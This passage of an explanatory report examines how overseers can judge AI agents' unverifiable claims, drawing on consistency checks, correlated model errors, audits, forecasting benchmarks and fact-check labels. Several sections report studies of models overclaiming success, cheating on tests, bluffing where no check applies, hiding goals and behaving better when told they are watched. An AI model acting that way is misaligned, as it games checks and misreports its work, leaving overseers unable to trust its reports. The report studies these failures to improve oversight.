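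They also asked GPT-4 for forecasts about related events. Its forecasts strongly violated the rule that the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 100% in 10.9% of cases, and Bayes' rule in 58.8%. When they told the model to consider the opposite question as well, strong violations of the negation rule fell to 2.9%. However, strong disagreements between its answers to differently worded versions of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, so a model can improve on one check without becoming more consistent in general.

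Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured a model's inconsistency as the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against it. Suppose the gambler sells the model one ticket that pays $1 if the replacement cells keep their capacity and another that pays $1 if they don't. If the model pays 50 cents for the first and 60 cents for the second, the gambler collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whatever happens.

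Models that passed more of these tests were generally better forecasters, but the correlation varied with the test and the set of questions. On questions from forecasting websites, violations of a rule about conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score (lower is better). For violations of the negation test, the correlation was 0.60 on those questions and −0.36 on questions from news articles.

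More recently, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) confirmed the link across models in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. They had 15 models forecast stock returns and found a rank correlation of 0.91 between consistency and accuracy. The gambler's guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2 cents to 20 cents per dollar staked, while the models' Brier scores differed by less than 0.02. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase the profit tenfold. Andrews and Sarkar also stress that consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent.

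For an overseer with one model, it matters more whether a check can identify which *answers* are unreliable. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested this with a rule that the engineer could apply to last winter's charging. Suppose the agent gives a 56% chance that lithium caused the failures. It also says that slower charging would have saved the cells with 90% probability if lithium was the cause and 5% if it wasn't. The overall probability should then be

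0.56 × 0.90 + 0.44 × 0.05 ≈ 0.53.

If the agent states 60% when asked directly, its four figures can't all be right, even though nobody will ever know what would have happened.

Potash gave seven current models problems of this form with known correct probabilities, and asked for each figure in a separate conversation. The direct answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the calculated ones by less than 2 percentage points on average. Weaker models were less consistent. In every model, larger inconsistencies went with larger errors (correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). Part of this link is arithmetic, because two very different answers to the same question can't both be close to the truth.

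The consistency check finds less as models improve. GPT-6.1 Sol's average error was about four times its average inconsistency (0.34 against 0.08, in log-odds), and only 2 of its 130 answers were seriously inconsistent. An overseer looking for contradictions would therefore have missed most of its error.

Removing a contradiction doesn't necessarily make the answers more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent, and found no reliable gain in accuracy. They warn that a model trained on consistency scores might learn to satisfy the checks without forecasting any better. For example, a model that always answers 50% passes several of them. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) examined the reasoning behind conflicting forecasts before reconciling them, which improved both consistency and accuracy. Inconsistencies therefore seem more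 useful as a reason to re-examine the answers than as a training target.

### Models that make the same mistakes

All these methods give good scores to errors that the sources share. If two agents learned the same false theory of battery failure from the same textbooks, each one's answer would help predict the other's. Both would do well under peer prediction and reciprocal scoring, and an agent that applied the false theory consistently would pass every consistency check. An agent that knew the theory was false would lose points for disagreeing with the others.

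How serious this is depends on how often different models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from hundreds of models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. On one set, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company were more likely to make the same mistakes, and so were more accurate models, even those from different companies. Several of the best models may therefore provide less independent evidence than an overseer would hope.

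Kim and colleagues also found that shared errors distort the verdicts of AI judges. When they used one model's answers as the answer key, weaker models looked more accurate than they were, because mistakes they shared with that model counted as correct.

Later studies found similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) is a much smaller, exploratory test with 46 difficult science questions. Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic were all wrong on six of them, and when the two companies' models shared a wrong answer, they gave it with high confidence.

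Agreement between two models is evidence that an answer is right, but it is weaker evidence when the models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each model is right on 80% of four-option questions. If their errors were independent and random, an answer they agreed on would be right 98% of the time. Suppose instead that both are wrong on 12% of the questions and pick the same wrong option in 60% of those cases. They then agree on the right answer for 72% of the questions and on a wrong one for about 7%, so an agreed answer is right 91% of the time. If they picked the same wrong option in 87% of those cases, as in the Colombian test, that would fall to 87%. In both cases, agreed answers are wrong several times as often as they would be if the errors were independent.

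Before relying on a group of models, an overseer can use questions with known answers to measure how much the models' errors overlap. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) counts how often two models give the same wrong answer among the cases where at least one of them is wrong. But this measures the overlap only on questions that somebody could mark.

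Disagreement is more informative, because two models that contradict each other can't both be right. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) used a second model to measure how improbable the wording of the first model's answer was. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, this measure ranked a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one 73% of the time, compared with 59% for the first model's own uncertainty and 50% for chance. The second model didn't need to be stronger than the first. All the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the findings on shared errors suggest that the best models might catch fewer of each other's mistakes.

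### A few checks against the truth

Sources can also agree by relying on something irrelevant. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) uses the example of students grading one another's essays. Reading an essay carefully takes effort, but its length and formatting are visible at a glance. If everyone grades on length, their grades match very well.

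The battery agents could do the same by answering "yes" whenever a battery's serial number is even. They would always agree, and once the predictor had learned the pattern, each would score ln(1/0.5) = 0.69 per question, compared with 0.19 for honest work. The guarantee behind peer prediction rules this out by assuming that each agent has only one private piece of information. Gao and colleagues proved that without this assumption, no method can ensure that honesty always scores highest if it compares only the sources' reports and doesn't know in advance how their information is related.

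In a 2014 experiment that Lehmann reviews, participants in a repeated peer-prediction game soon coordinated on dishonest answers that paid more. A comparison group that received a flat fee was more truthful. The result might not apply to harder tasks, because the game made coordination easy by displaying the possible payments, and telling the truth took no effort. But reinforcement learning also consists of many rounds with feedback. Language models might not need to coordinate deliberately, since similar training could lead them to rely on the same superficial cues.

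Gao and colleagues instead propose checking a random share of the answers against a trusted source, paying for accuracy on those, and paying a flat amount for the rest. They compared this with a mixed scheme that uses peer prediction for the unchecked answers. For all the peer-prediction methods they knew of that fitted their setting, they proved that the mixed scheme needs more checks, even though it has an extra source of information.

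The serial-number example shows why. Suppose honest work costs an agent 0.1 per question, and an honest agent earns 1 point more than a careless one whenever a check takes place. With flat pay for the unchecked answers, honest work is worthwhile if the overseer checks more than 10% of them. With peer prediction, the agents also gain 0.5 on every unchecked answer by using the serial numbers. If *a* is the share of answers checked, honest work pays better than that only when

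*a* − 0.5(1 − *a*) > 0.1,

which requires checking more than 40%. Peer prediction makes things worse here because the checks have to outweigh the reward for coordinating as well as the cost of the work.

This is a strong argument for spending money on random audits when a laboratory could test some of the claims. But flat pay gives the agent no reason to work carefully on the question about last winter's charging if it can tell that nobody can check its answer. Peer prediction does give it a reason, but the agent could earn the same reward by repeating a mistake that other models also make.

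## Does accuracy on checkable claims carry over to the rest?

Track records, trained calibration and training penalties all depend on claims that somebody could check. Overseers who rely on any of them for a claim they cannot verify, like the one about last winter's charging, are assuming that accuracy on checkable claims carries over to it, though they rarely say so.

### The assumption

Let *T* mean that a claim is true and *C* that the overseer can check it. Let *X* stand for everything else the overseer knows about the claim, such as its subject and the agent's stated confidence. Accuracy on checked claims is a sound estimate of accuracy on unchecked ones only if

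P(*T* | *C*, *X*) = P(*T* | not *C*, *X*).

The assumption is that, among claims with the same *X*, those that can be checked are as likely to be true as those that can't. Statisticians call a similar assumption about gaps in survey data "missing at random". An overseer who picks claims to check at random makes the assumption true for every claim that could have been picked, but that excludes claims nobody can check.

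Suppose the battery agent has made 1,000 claims over many reports. Engineers were able to check 600 of them and found that 570, or 95%, were correct. The agent could still be right about only 240, or 60%, of the other 400. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| Cause of the gap | Kind of claim | Correct among checked | Correct among unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder questions | Readings from logs | 540 of 540 | 80 of 80 |
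| Harder questions | Diagnoses | 30 of 60 | 160 of 320 |
| Different behavior | Readings from logs | 300 of 300 | 160 of 200 |
| Different behavior | Diagnoses | 270 of 300 | 80 of 200 |

In the first case, the agent's accuracy on each kind of claim is the same whether or not anyone can check the claim, but most of the unchecked claims are diagnoses, which it gets wrong half the time. An engineer with separate records for readings and diagnoses would correctly estimate its accuracy on the unchecked claims as (80 × 100% + 320 × 50%) / 400 = 60%.

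In the second case, the agent is less careful when it expects no check. The same calculation gives (200 × 100% + 200 × 90%) / 400 = 95%, so separate records don't help. The engineer could discover the problem only by checking claims that the agent thought nobody would check.

Without any assumption about the unchecked claims, the engineer knows only that the agent's overall accuracy is between 57% and 97%. The record can also understate the agent's accuracy if engineers check mainly the claims that look suspicious.

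The tests of track records described earlier don't establish whether accuracy on checkable claims carries over to claims that can't be checked. Cooke's cross-validation tested the weights on held-out questions of the same kind as the questions used to set them. Model rankings on VeriScore changed between biographies and ordinary requests, even though both contained checkable claims.

### Harder questions

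Claims are often hard to check for the same reason that they are hard to get right. The 90-page derivation, for example, gives the agent many chances to make a mistake and the engineer many pages to read. But some claims that are hard to check are easy to get right. The agent should easily know whether it repeated its analysis in the unlogged session, although nobody else can find out.

Some evidence suggests that models also describe their work less honestly when a task is hard. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversell their work, leave out problems and stop early while claiming to have finished, mostly on larger or more difficult tasks and on those that a program can't easily check. The essay is based on one researcher's experience rather than a controlled comparison, and it doesn't separate the effect of difficulty from that of lacking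 a check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) cites figures for the extreme case of impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

A record of good work may not predict honesty, even on the same tasks. *K-Bench* (2026) graded AI agents on real requests from scientists and found overclaiming in between 6.4% and 68.2% of assessments, depending on the model. Graders found it in 9.7% of assessments of GPT-5.6 Luna and 32.6% of those of Claude Opus 5, though the two models had nearly the same overall score. An overseer therefore needs a record of the specific failing that matters, because average quality is a poor guide to it.

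### Behavior when no check is likely

Training can teach a model to behave differently where nobody can check it. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained small models to judge whether Python functions were correct. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function failed, which a program could confirm. It could also answer "correct", which testing can never fully confirm. The model received a reward of *b* for answering "correct", without any check, and *r* for a working counterexample.

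Suppose the function is buggy and the model finds a working counterexample with probability *p*. Trying to find one earns *pr* on average, while answering "correct" is a bluff that always earns *b*. Honesty should therefore survive training only if

*pr*/*b* > 1.

One of the code models started with a 0.735 chance, *p*, of succeeding when it made an honest attempt. If an honest success and a bluff both got a reward of 1, honest attempts would average 0.735 and bluffs would average 1. The reward for an honest success, *r*, therefore has to be at least 1.36 times the reward for a bluff, *b*, for honesty to do as well as bluffing.

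The rule predicted the results well. Bottman and Oblomkov tested it in seven conditions, including logic puzzles and school mathematics problems where the unchecked answer was "I don't know". No run with *pr*/*b* above 1 ended in near-constant bluffing, but in six of the conditions, runs with a low enough ratio ended that way. A few runs with a ratio slightly below 1 avoided this outcome because the model got better at finding valid evidence before bluffing took over. Raising the reward for counterexamples much further caused the opposite error. At a ratio of 3, both code models called about half of the *correct* programs buggy.

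Such a run could mislead an overseer who relies on track records. Training tends to improve the counterexamples a model gives, even as the model gives fewer of them and bluffs instead. Its record on answers that a program can check may improve while its other answers get worse. In one set of logic puzzles, a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity could still tell which answer was true after the model had stopped giving it, so the model had apparently learned to bluff without losing the information it needed to answer honestly.

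A model may also behave differently when told it will be checked. In *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), a coding agent cheated on 22 of 60 tasks, but on only 8 when it read one sentence saying that an AI reviewer would read the transcript. Such warnings don't seem to improve every kind of honesty. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), models that had received hints mentioned them in 20.7% of their explanations, and in 21.8% when told that someone was monitoring their reasoning, a difference small enough to be chance. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that recent models often recognize when they are being tested. This makes good behavior in a test weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere.

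### Short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs

The same problem arises with human forecasters, who often answer both questions that will resolve within three years and questions that won't resolve in their lifetimes. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked both kinds of question. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part between June and October 2022, some of them superforecasters and the others specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

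By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares people's accuracy on those questions with their estimates of various long-term risks to humanity. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Nobody knows yet who is right about the long run, so the institute could only correlate forecasters' accuracy with their beliefs about long-run risk. It found that accurate forecasters did not lean toward either high or low estimates. This does not show that track records are useless for long-run questions, because accurate forecasters could still make better long-run forecasts than other people. Suppose the right estimate of some risk is 3%. Three accurate forecasters say 2%, 3% and 4%, while three inaccurate ones say 0%, 3% and 6%. Both groups average 3%, so accuracy and belief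 are uncorrelated, yet the accurate forecasters are typically closer to the right estimate.

The test also had little power to detect a modest link. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, and 38 questions give a noisy measure of accuracy. With 169 people, a correlation must reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant. If people's scores on one set of questions correlated at 0.4 with their scores on another, about what the Good Judgment Project found between seasons, a true correlation of 0.2 between skill and belief would appear as only 0.2 × √0.4 ≈ 0.13, below that threshold.

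Educated members of the public, who served as a comparison group, scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual superforecasters and specialists failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend. Those algorithms do well when change is slow and dramatic events are rare, so matching them is weak evidence that someone can foresee an unprecedented catastrophe.

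Which group was more accurate also depended on the topic. On four measures of AI progress, including a gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, while superforecasters had given them 9.7%. Both groups were too optimistic about the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, but the superforecasters were closer. The AI results are weak evidence for trusting the specialists' long-run forecasts, which were more worried about AI. All four results reflect one trend, faster progress than people expected, and anticipating progress is a different skill from estimating the chance of a disaster.

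*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) raises the possibility that people forecast differently when their forecasts won't be checked soon. Participants who were very worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. The researchers consider this consistent with people looking for evidence that confirms their views when the risk of embarrassing feedback is lower. But anyone who sincerely expects dangerous AI to arrive after 2040 would also give low estimates for the near term and high ones for later.

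### Have AI models matched superforecasters?

The best-known record of AI forecasting comes from ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Half of its questions are about data series such as stock prices and conflict statistics. The other half, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. On an early leaderboard for data questions alone, 17 submissions ranked above superforecasters. *AIA Forecaster* had already reported parity on the benchmark for another system in November 2025.

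"Indistinguishable" means the data could not rule out equal accuracy, which is weaker than showing it. The institute acknowledged this and said the results fit parity better than AI superiority. It also warned that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round for fall 2026.

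Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human baseline came from individuals who worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although superforecasters normally do better in teams. It also complained that many market questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, were unlike those that decision-makers ask. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but these are reasonable objections to the claim that AI has matched superforecasters at their best.

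AI does worse in other comparisons. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the post that prompted the institute's report, includes results from the forecasting website Metaculus. As of May 2026, general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude were still far behind the site's professional forecasters, though that comparison leaves out systems built specifically for forecasting.

### How much of the score comes from the price?

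Of Good Judgment's objections to ForecastBench, the most important for unverifiable claims is that the benchmark shows forecasters the current market price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated how a forecaster who only repeated the price would score on market questions. The benchmark's index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), adjusted for difficulty, so always answering 50% scores 50.

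| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always answers 50% | 50 |
| The benchmark's own model runs, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Repeats the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, who also saw the price | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Repeating the price therefore gives about four-fifths of Cassi's advantage over always answering 50%. Dominus tested 527 sets of forecasts, and 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. Cassi and the superforecasters did beat the price when tested individually, and Dominus thinks those results are fair to count because other people had singled out both before the analysis. Dominus also cautions that a forecast close to the price doesn't prove that the forecaster copied it.

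A second analysis, *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), measured how much a forecast helps someone who already knows the market price, using 25 rounds up to May 2026. Adding a frontier model's forecast to the price raised the probability assigned to the actual outcome by about 0.1% on average. Adding superforecasters' forecasts raised it by about 9%, though only one round of human forecasts was available. Newer models added no more than older ones. Systems that did their own research seemed to do slightly better, but the evidence for this was fragile. The organization behind the analysis also develops forecasting systems.

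The engineer has no such price for the claim about last winter's charging, because a prediction market can't pay out on a question that never resolves and so nobody has a reason to trade on it. With no price to repeat, the score of 51.5 without the price is a better guide here than 68.1 or 76.6. That score is probably too low for the best current systems, because it pools two years of rounds in which the models lacked the search tools those systems use.

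AI forecasting looks better on the data questions. These have no crowd forecast to copy, and AI systems do well on them by looking up past values and working out how often similar changes occurred. If the company has good failure records, the forecast that at least 30 more cells will fail is this kind of question. The claim about last winter has neither a market price nor a set of past outcomes that would settle it, so success on either half of ForecastBench is weak evidence that the AI is right about it.

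*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives two more reasons not to extrapolate from a high rank. First, a test's questions can come heavily from one source. In one count, 3,220 of ForecastBench's 6,402 questions came from a single database of armed conflicts. Second, many outcomes depend on the same event. Suppose every question in a test depends on an election with even odds. A forecaster who answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25. One who treats a particular result as certain gets either 0 or 1, for an average of 0.5, which is much worse. But if several forecasters take that gamble on different results, one of them will top the leaderboard, so an overseer who picks the top-ranked model may be picking a lucky one.

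### Does trained honesty carry over?

A developer might hope that training a model to be honest on easily checked claims will make it honest everywhere. Several experiments support part of this hope, since training on one kind of checkable question often helps on another. RLCR, for example, halved calibration error on question sets outside its training, though a large error remained. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model to state its confidence on mathematics alone, then tested it on SimpleQA's factual questions. The model's calibration improved and became comparable to that of much stronger models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it got very few answers right. Its confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones comparatively well.

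The benefit can depend on the training material. *CalibraRL* (2026) trained a separate model on each of three sets of factual questions and tested each model on all three. The habit of abstaining transferred better between some sets than others, even though all three had answer keys and covered general knowledge.

The most encouraging result involves a much larger gap between training and test. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer had been correct. They then gave the model long tasks with a hidden second goal and told it to keep that goal secret. Before the training, it always denied having a hidden goal. Afterwards, it almost always admitted one when asked directly and almost never confessed to a goal it didn't have. On a scale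 where 1 is perfect detection, the score rose from 0 to 0.98.

This is good evidence that a habit of admitting mistakes can spread far beyond the questions used to train it. But the model could read the hidden goal in its own instructions, so it only had to be willing to report information it plainly had. The experiment doesn't show that training would make a model more accurate about what caused a battery to fail. Questions about whether the model had done harm also worked less well than direct questions about hidden goals.

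*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about its own behavior that researchers could check by running it, such as how it would respond to an altered prompt. They then tested it on five kinds of misconduct absent from the training, including flattery, lying under pressure and cheating on code. It ranked a transcript with the misconduct above one without it 90.7% of the time on average, compared with 86.4% for a model given general honesty training. Larger outside models trained on the same data scored below 70%, so access to the model's own workings seems to have mattered.

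Those tests all had known answers. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to claims that nobody can settle. It tests ways to extract a model's judgment of whether a statement is true. One method trained a classifier on the model's internal activity, using easy labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to harder material. Others used no labels.

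The methods often picked up something other than truth, which the researchers could detect only because they had the right answers. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with a solution to a mathematics problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. When the task was to label politicians' statements as factually correct or incorrect, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth.

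They also mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgments, which have no agreed answer. A good method would give the value judgments scores near the middle, but every method that lacked correct labels for the mixed material gave them scores about as extreme as the mathematics scores. An overseer who relied on such scores to judge the claim about last winter's charging might therefore get a confident answer that has no basis.

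These failures are weaker evidence against training models to be honest, because Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that fine-tune the model itself. They also used Llama 3.1, which is old by late-2026 standards. Their easy-to-hard classifier did have one clear success. Using the larger version of Llama, and after learning only from comparisons of numbers, it ranked malicious computer commands as more suspect than safe ones 87% of the time.

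No experiment can directly measure whether honesty carries over to claims that nobody can ever settle, because that would require settling them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* makes this point about AI research, and suggests testing on tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, or on finished research too recent for the model to have learned the results. The battery company could do something similar by recording the agent's diagnoses before the engineer can check them, then opening a random sample of cells. If the agent were right about 95% of log readings but only 60% of the diagnoses later tested in a laboratory, the engineer would have good reason to doubt its untested diagnoses. If both figures were 95%, that would be reassuring about the untested cells, but less so about last winter's charging, which could not have been in the sample.

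## How people and AI judges respond to missing or partial checks

Often one person checks a claim and another acts on it. Suppose the engineer adds notes to the battery report and passes it to a manager, who will decide on the charging settings. Discounting works only if the manager takes "unverified" to mean that nobody has settled the claim. Experiments with fact-checking labels suggest that people often infer more than that. They lean toward disbelieving a claim labeled as lacking evidence, and toward believing an unlabeled claim when others carry warnings.

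### "Lack of evidence" labels

Park, Park and colleagues (2021), in *The presence of unexpected biases in online fact-checking*, surveyed 11,145 Americans aged 18 to 36 about ten rumors that the fact-checking website Snopes had rated unproven. Participants rated a rumor from −2 (definitely false) to 2 (definitely true). They then saw one of five invented verdicts, or none, and rated the rumor again. Two of the verdicts were "mostly true" and "mostly false". The other three were in between:

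- "Mixed evidence" meant that fact-checkers' ratings covered the whole range from true to false.
- "Divided evidence" meant that fact-checkers were split between definitely true and definitely false.
- "Lack of evidence" meant that there was not enough information to judge.

People shown a "lack of evidence" verdict gave final ratings 0.21 points lower than people shown no verdict, close to the effect of a "mostly false" verdict. Verdicts of mixed or divided evidence made no significant difference. The researchers conclude that people can tolerate an even split between true and false, but tend to reject a claim when they have no information about the odds.

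Missing evidence counts against a claim only when evidence should exist. The label in this experiment didn't indicate that it should, so the label was a poor reason to treat a rumor almost as if fact-checkers had found it mostly false.

The 0.21 drop is small on a scale from −2 to 2, though 53% of participants already thought their rumor was false, which left limited room for a fall. Park and colleagues call their findings suggestive because they used only ten rumors. The drop was similar across political groups (0.18 for liberals, 0.25 for moderates and 0.28 for conservatives), but the figure for liberals was not statistically significant. People also lean toward disbelief without any label. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025), a meta-analysis with 194,438 participants, found that people were better at rating false news as false than at rating true news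 as true. That tendency can't explain the 0.21 drop, because Park and colleagues' comparison group would have shared it.

Disbelief may also be harder to correct than belief. Among people who had believed their rumor, a "mostly false" verdict lowered ratings by 0.82 points compared with no verdict. Among those who had disbelieved it, a "mostly true" verdict raised ratings by 0.59 points.

If the engineer writes "no evidence" beside the lithium claim, the manager may therefore read that as "probably false" and not send any cells to the laboratory. A note such as "untested, needs a laboratory, about 56% likely" would make that reading less likely, though Park and colleagues did not test such wording.

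### The implied truth effect

The engineer might instead mark only the claim that turned out to be wrong, the date of the firmware update. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) examines how this kind of marking affects the unmarked claims. In the first study, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. Some participants saw six of the false headlines with the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook had introduced after the 2016 election.

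On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the average rating of false headlines from 0.220 to 0.187. But the average rating rose to 0.229 for false headlines without a warning, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. These changes are tiny, perhaps because many people did not notice the warning. Still, the side effect was substantial relative to the warning's benefit, at about a third of its size.

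The second study used a conspicuous red "FALSE" stamp and asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. One group saw the stamp on three-quarters of the false headlines. Another group saw "FALSE" stamps at the same rate, and also saw "TRUE" stamps on three-quarters of the true headlines.

| Headlines people would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
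|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, not stamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, not stamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |

With only "FALSE" stamps, people became more willing to share unstamped false headlines. Adding "TRUE" stamps removed this effect and slightly reversed it. Participants had been told that a headline without a stamp might be true or unchecked, yet 38.3% of the "FALSE"-only group thought that such headlines had been checked and verified, compared with 16.0% of the group that saw both stamps. The second study measured willingness to share, so it doesn't show directly that "TRUE" stamps correct people's beliefs.

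### Why a missing warning is evidence

Pennycook and colleagues argue that the effect follows from Bayes' rule. Let *p* be the reader's initial probability that a claim is true, *c* the chance that somebody checked it, and *e* the chance that a check gets the answer wrong. A true claim escapes a warning with probability 1 − *ce*, and a false one with probability 1 − *c*(1 − *e*). So

P(true | no warning) = *p*(1 − *ce*) / [*p*(1 − *ce*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*(1 − *e*))].

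This is higher than *p* whenever checkers check some claims and are right more often than wrong. If they also mark the claims they confirm, and check true and false claims at the same rate, a claim without a mark is unchecked and the reader's estimate should stay at *p*.

Participants in the second study therefore had good reason to trust headlines without a stamp. The researchers had told them that 75% of the headlines had been checked, and half were in fact true. If the checks were accurate, the formula puts the chance that an unstamped headline was true at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 80%. In the "FALSE"-only group, 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines were true.

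The same reasoning misleads when some claims are much easier to check than others. Suppose the manager knows that the engineer settled 13 of the 20 claims but not which ones. If the manager starts at 56% for the lithium claim and assumes that checks are accurate, its lack of a warning seems to raise the probability to

0.56 / (0.56 + 0.44 × 0.35) ≈ 0.78.

But the engineer could never have put a warning on this claim, so the missing warning isn't evidence either way and the estimate should stay at 56%. The $5,000 laboratory test is worth paying for only if the estimate is below 75%. If the manager raised the estimate above that, they would skip the test and lose $3,750 on average. AI reports are especially prone to this problem because the claims that overseers manage to check are usually the easy ones.

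Marking the 12 confirmed claims as well would solve most of the problem, because the manager would then know that the seven unmarked claims were open. But the manager might trust those seven slightly less than they should, as people did in the last column of the table. Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between reducing belief in false headlines and undermining belief in true ones.

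They also warn that warnings could increase the spread of false news overall if fact-checkers catch fewer than a third of false headlines. Their figures for false headlines put the break-even point at about 21% in the first study and 32% in the second. These estimates assume that the side effect stays the same size however few headlines get a warning, when it should shrink if readers know that checks are rare. For a reader who follows Bayes' rule, with error-free checks, warnings raise the average belief in false claims only if

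*c* < (1 − *p*)*c*′,

where *c* is now the share of false claims that somebody actually checked and *c*′ the share that the reader assumes. If half of all claims are false and readers assume that 75% were checked, the true share has to be below 37.5% for this to happen. Readers who know the true share can't be misled in this way on average, so an overseer should state how many claims were checked as well as which ones.

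Later research supports the direct effect of warnings but leaves their side effects less settled. The Psychologist describes a meta-analysis of 21 studies with 14,133 adults, which found that warning labels can slow the spread of misinformation even among people who distrust fact-checkers. Jia and Lee (2024), in *Journalistic interventions matter*, note that other studies found little effect. They asked 1,003 American adults to rate the effectiveness of various labels on a seven-point scale. Labels from professional fact-checkers averaged 4.24 and labels from algorithms 4.02. This suggests that people might take an AI judge's marks slightly less seriously, but the survey measured opinions of labels, not their effect on belief.

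Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, cite two earlier experiments on how readers respond to AI verdicts. In one, fact-checks written by a language model did not help readers tell true headlines from false ones, and an "unsure" answer from the model still influenced them. In the other, readers who saw a convincing but wrong explanation did worse than readers who saw nothing. Showing readers the retrieved passages instead was safer.

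### How far fact-checkers agree

Even if readers understood every label, the labels would be of little use if two careful checkers gave different ones to the same claim. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared two American outlets, PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker. Both outlets had checked only one in ten of the statements. They agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in the range from "half true" to "mostly false".

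An early draft of Lim's paper reported that 14 of 70 statements got completely opposite ratings, which led to some mocking headlines. Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, showed that this was misleading. No claim was rated true by one outlet and false by another. The draft had divided each five-point scale into two halves, so neighboring ratings on either side of the middle counted as opposites.

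*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared the same two outlets' ratings of statements Donald Trump made during his first presidency. The severity ratings correlated at only 0.45, but the Post's database contained only statements it considered false or misleading, and such a narrow range tends to lower a correlation. The outlets agreed almost perfectly on statements PolitiFact gave its worst rating, "pants on fire", while the Post's ratings of statements PolitiFact called "half true" looked almost random. Markowitz and colleagues found near consensus across the fact-checkers they compared on the simpler question of whether a statement was true or false.

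A fact-checker who rates a claim "half true" has usually found evidence about it, however, so the rating doesn't mean "unverified". *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (2023), which compares Snopes and PolitiFact, comes closer to addressing whether checkers agree that a claim is unsettled. The two sites gave identical ratings to 521 of 749 matching claims. The table shows why their ratings differed on the other 228.

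| Reason for different ratings | Claims |
|---|---|
| The outlets use different rating scales | 98 |
| They focused on different aspects of the claim | 59 |
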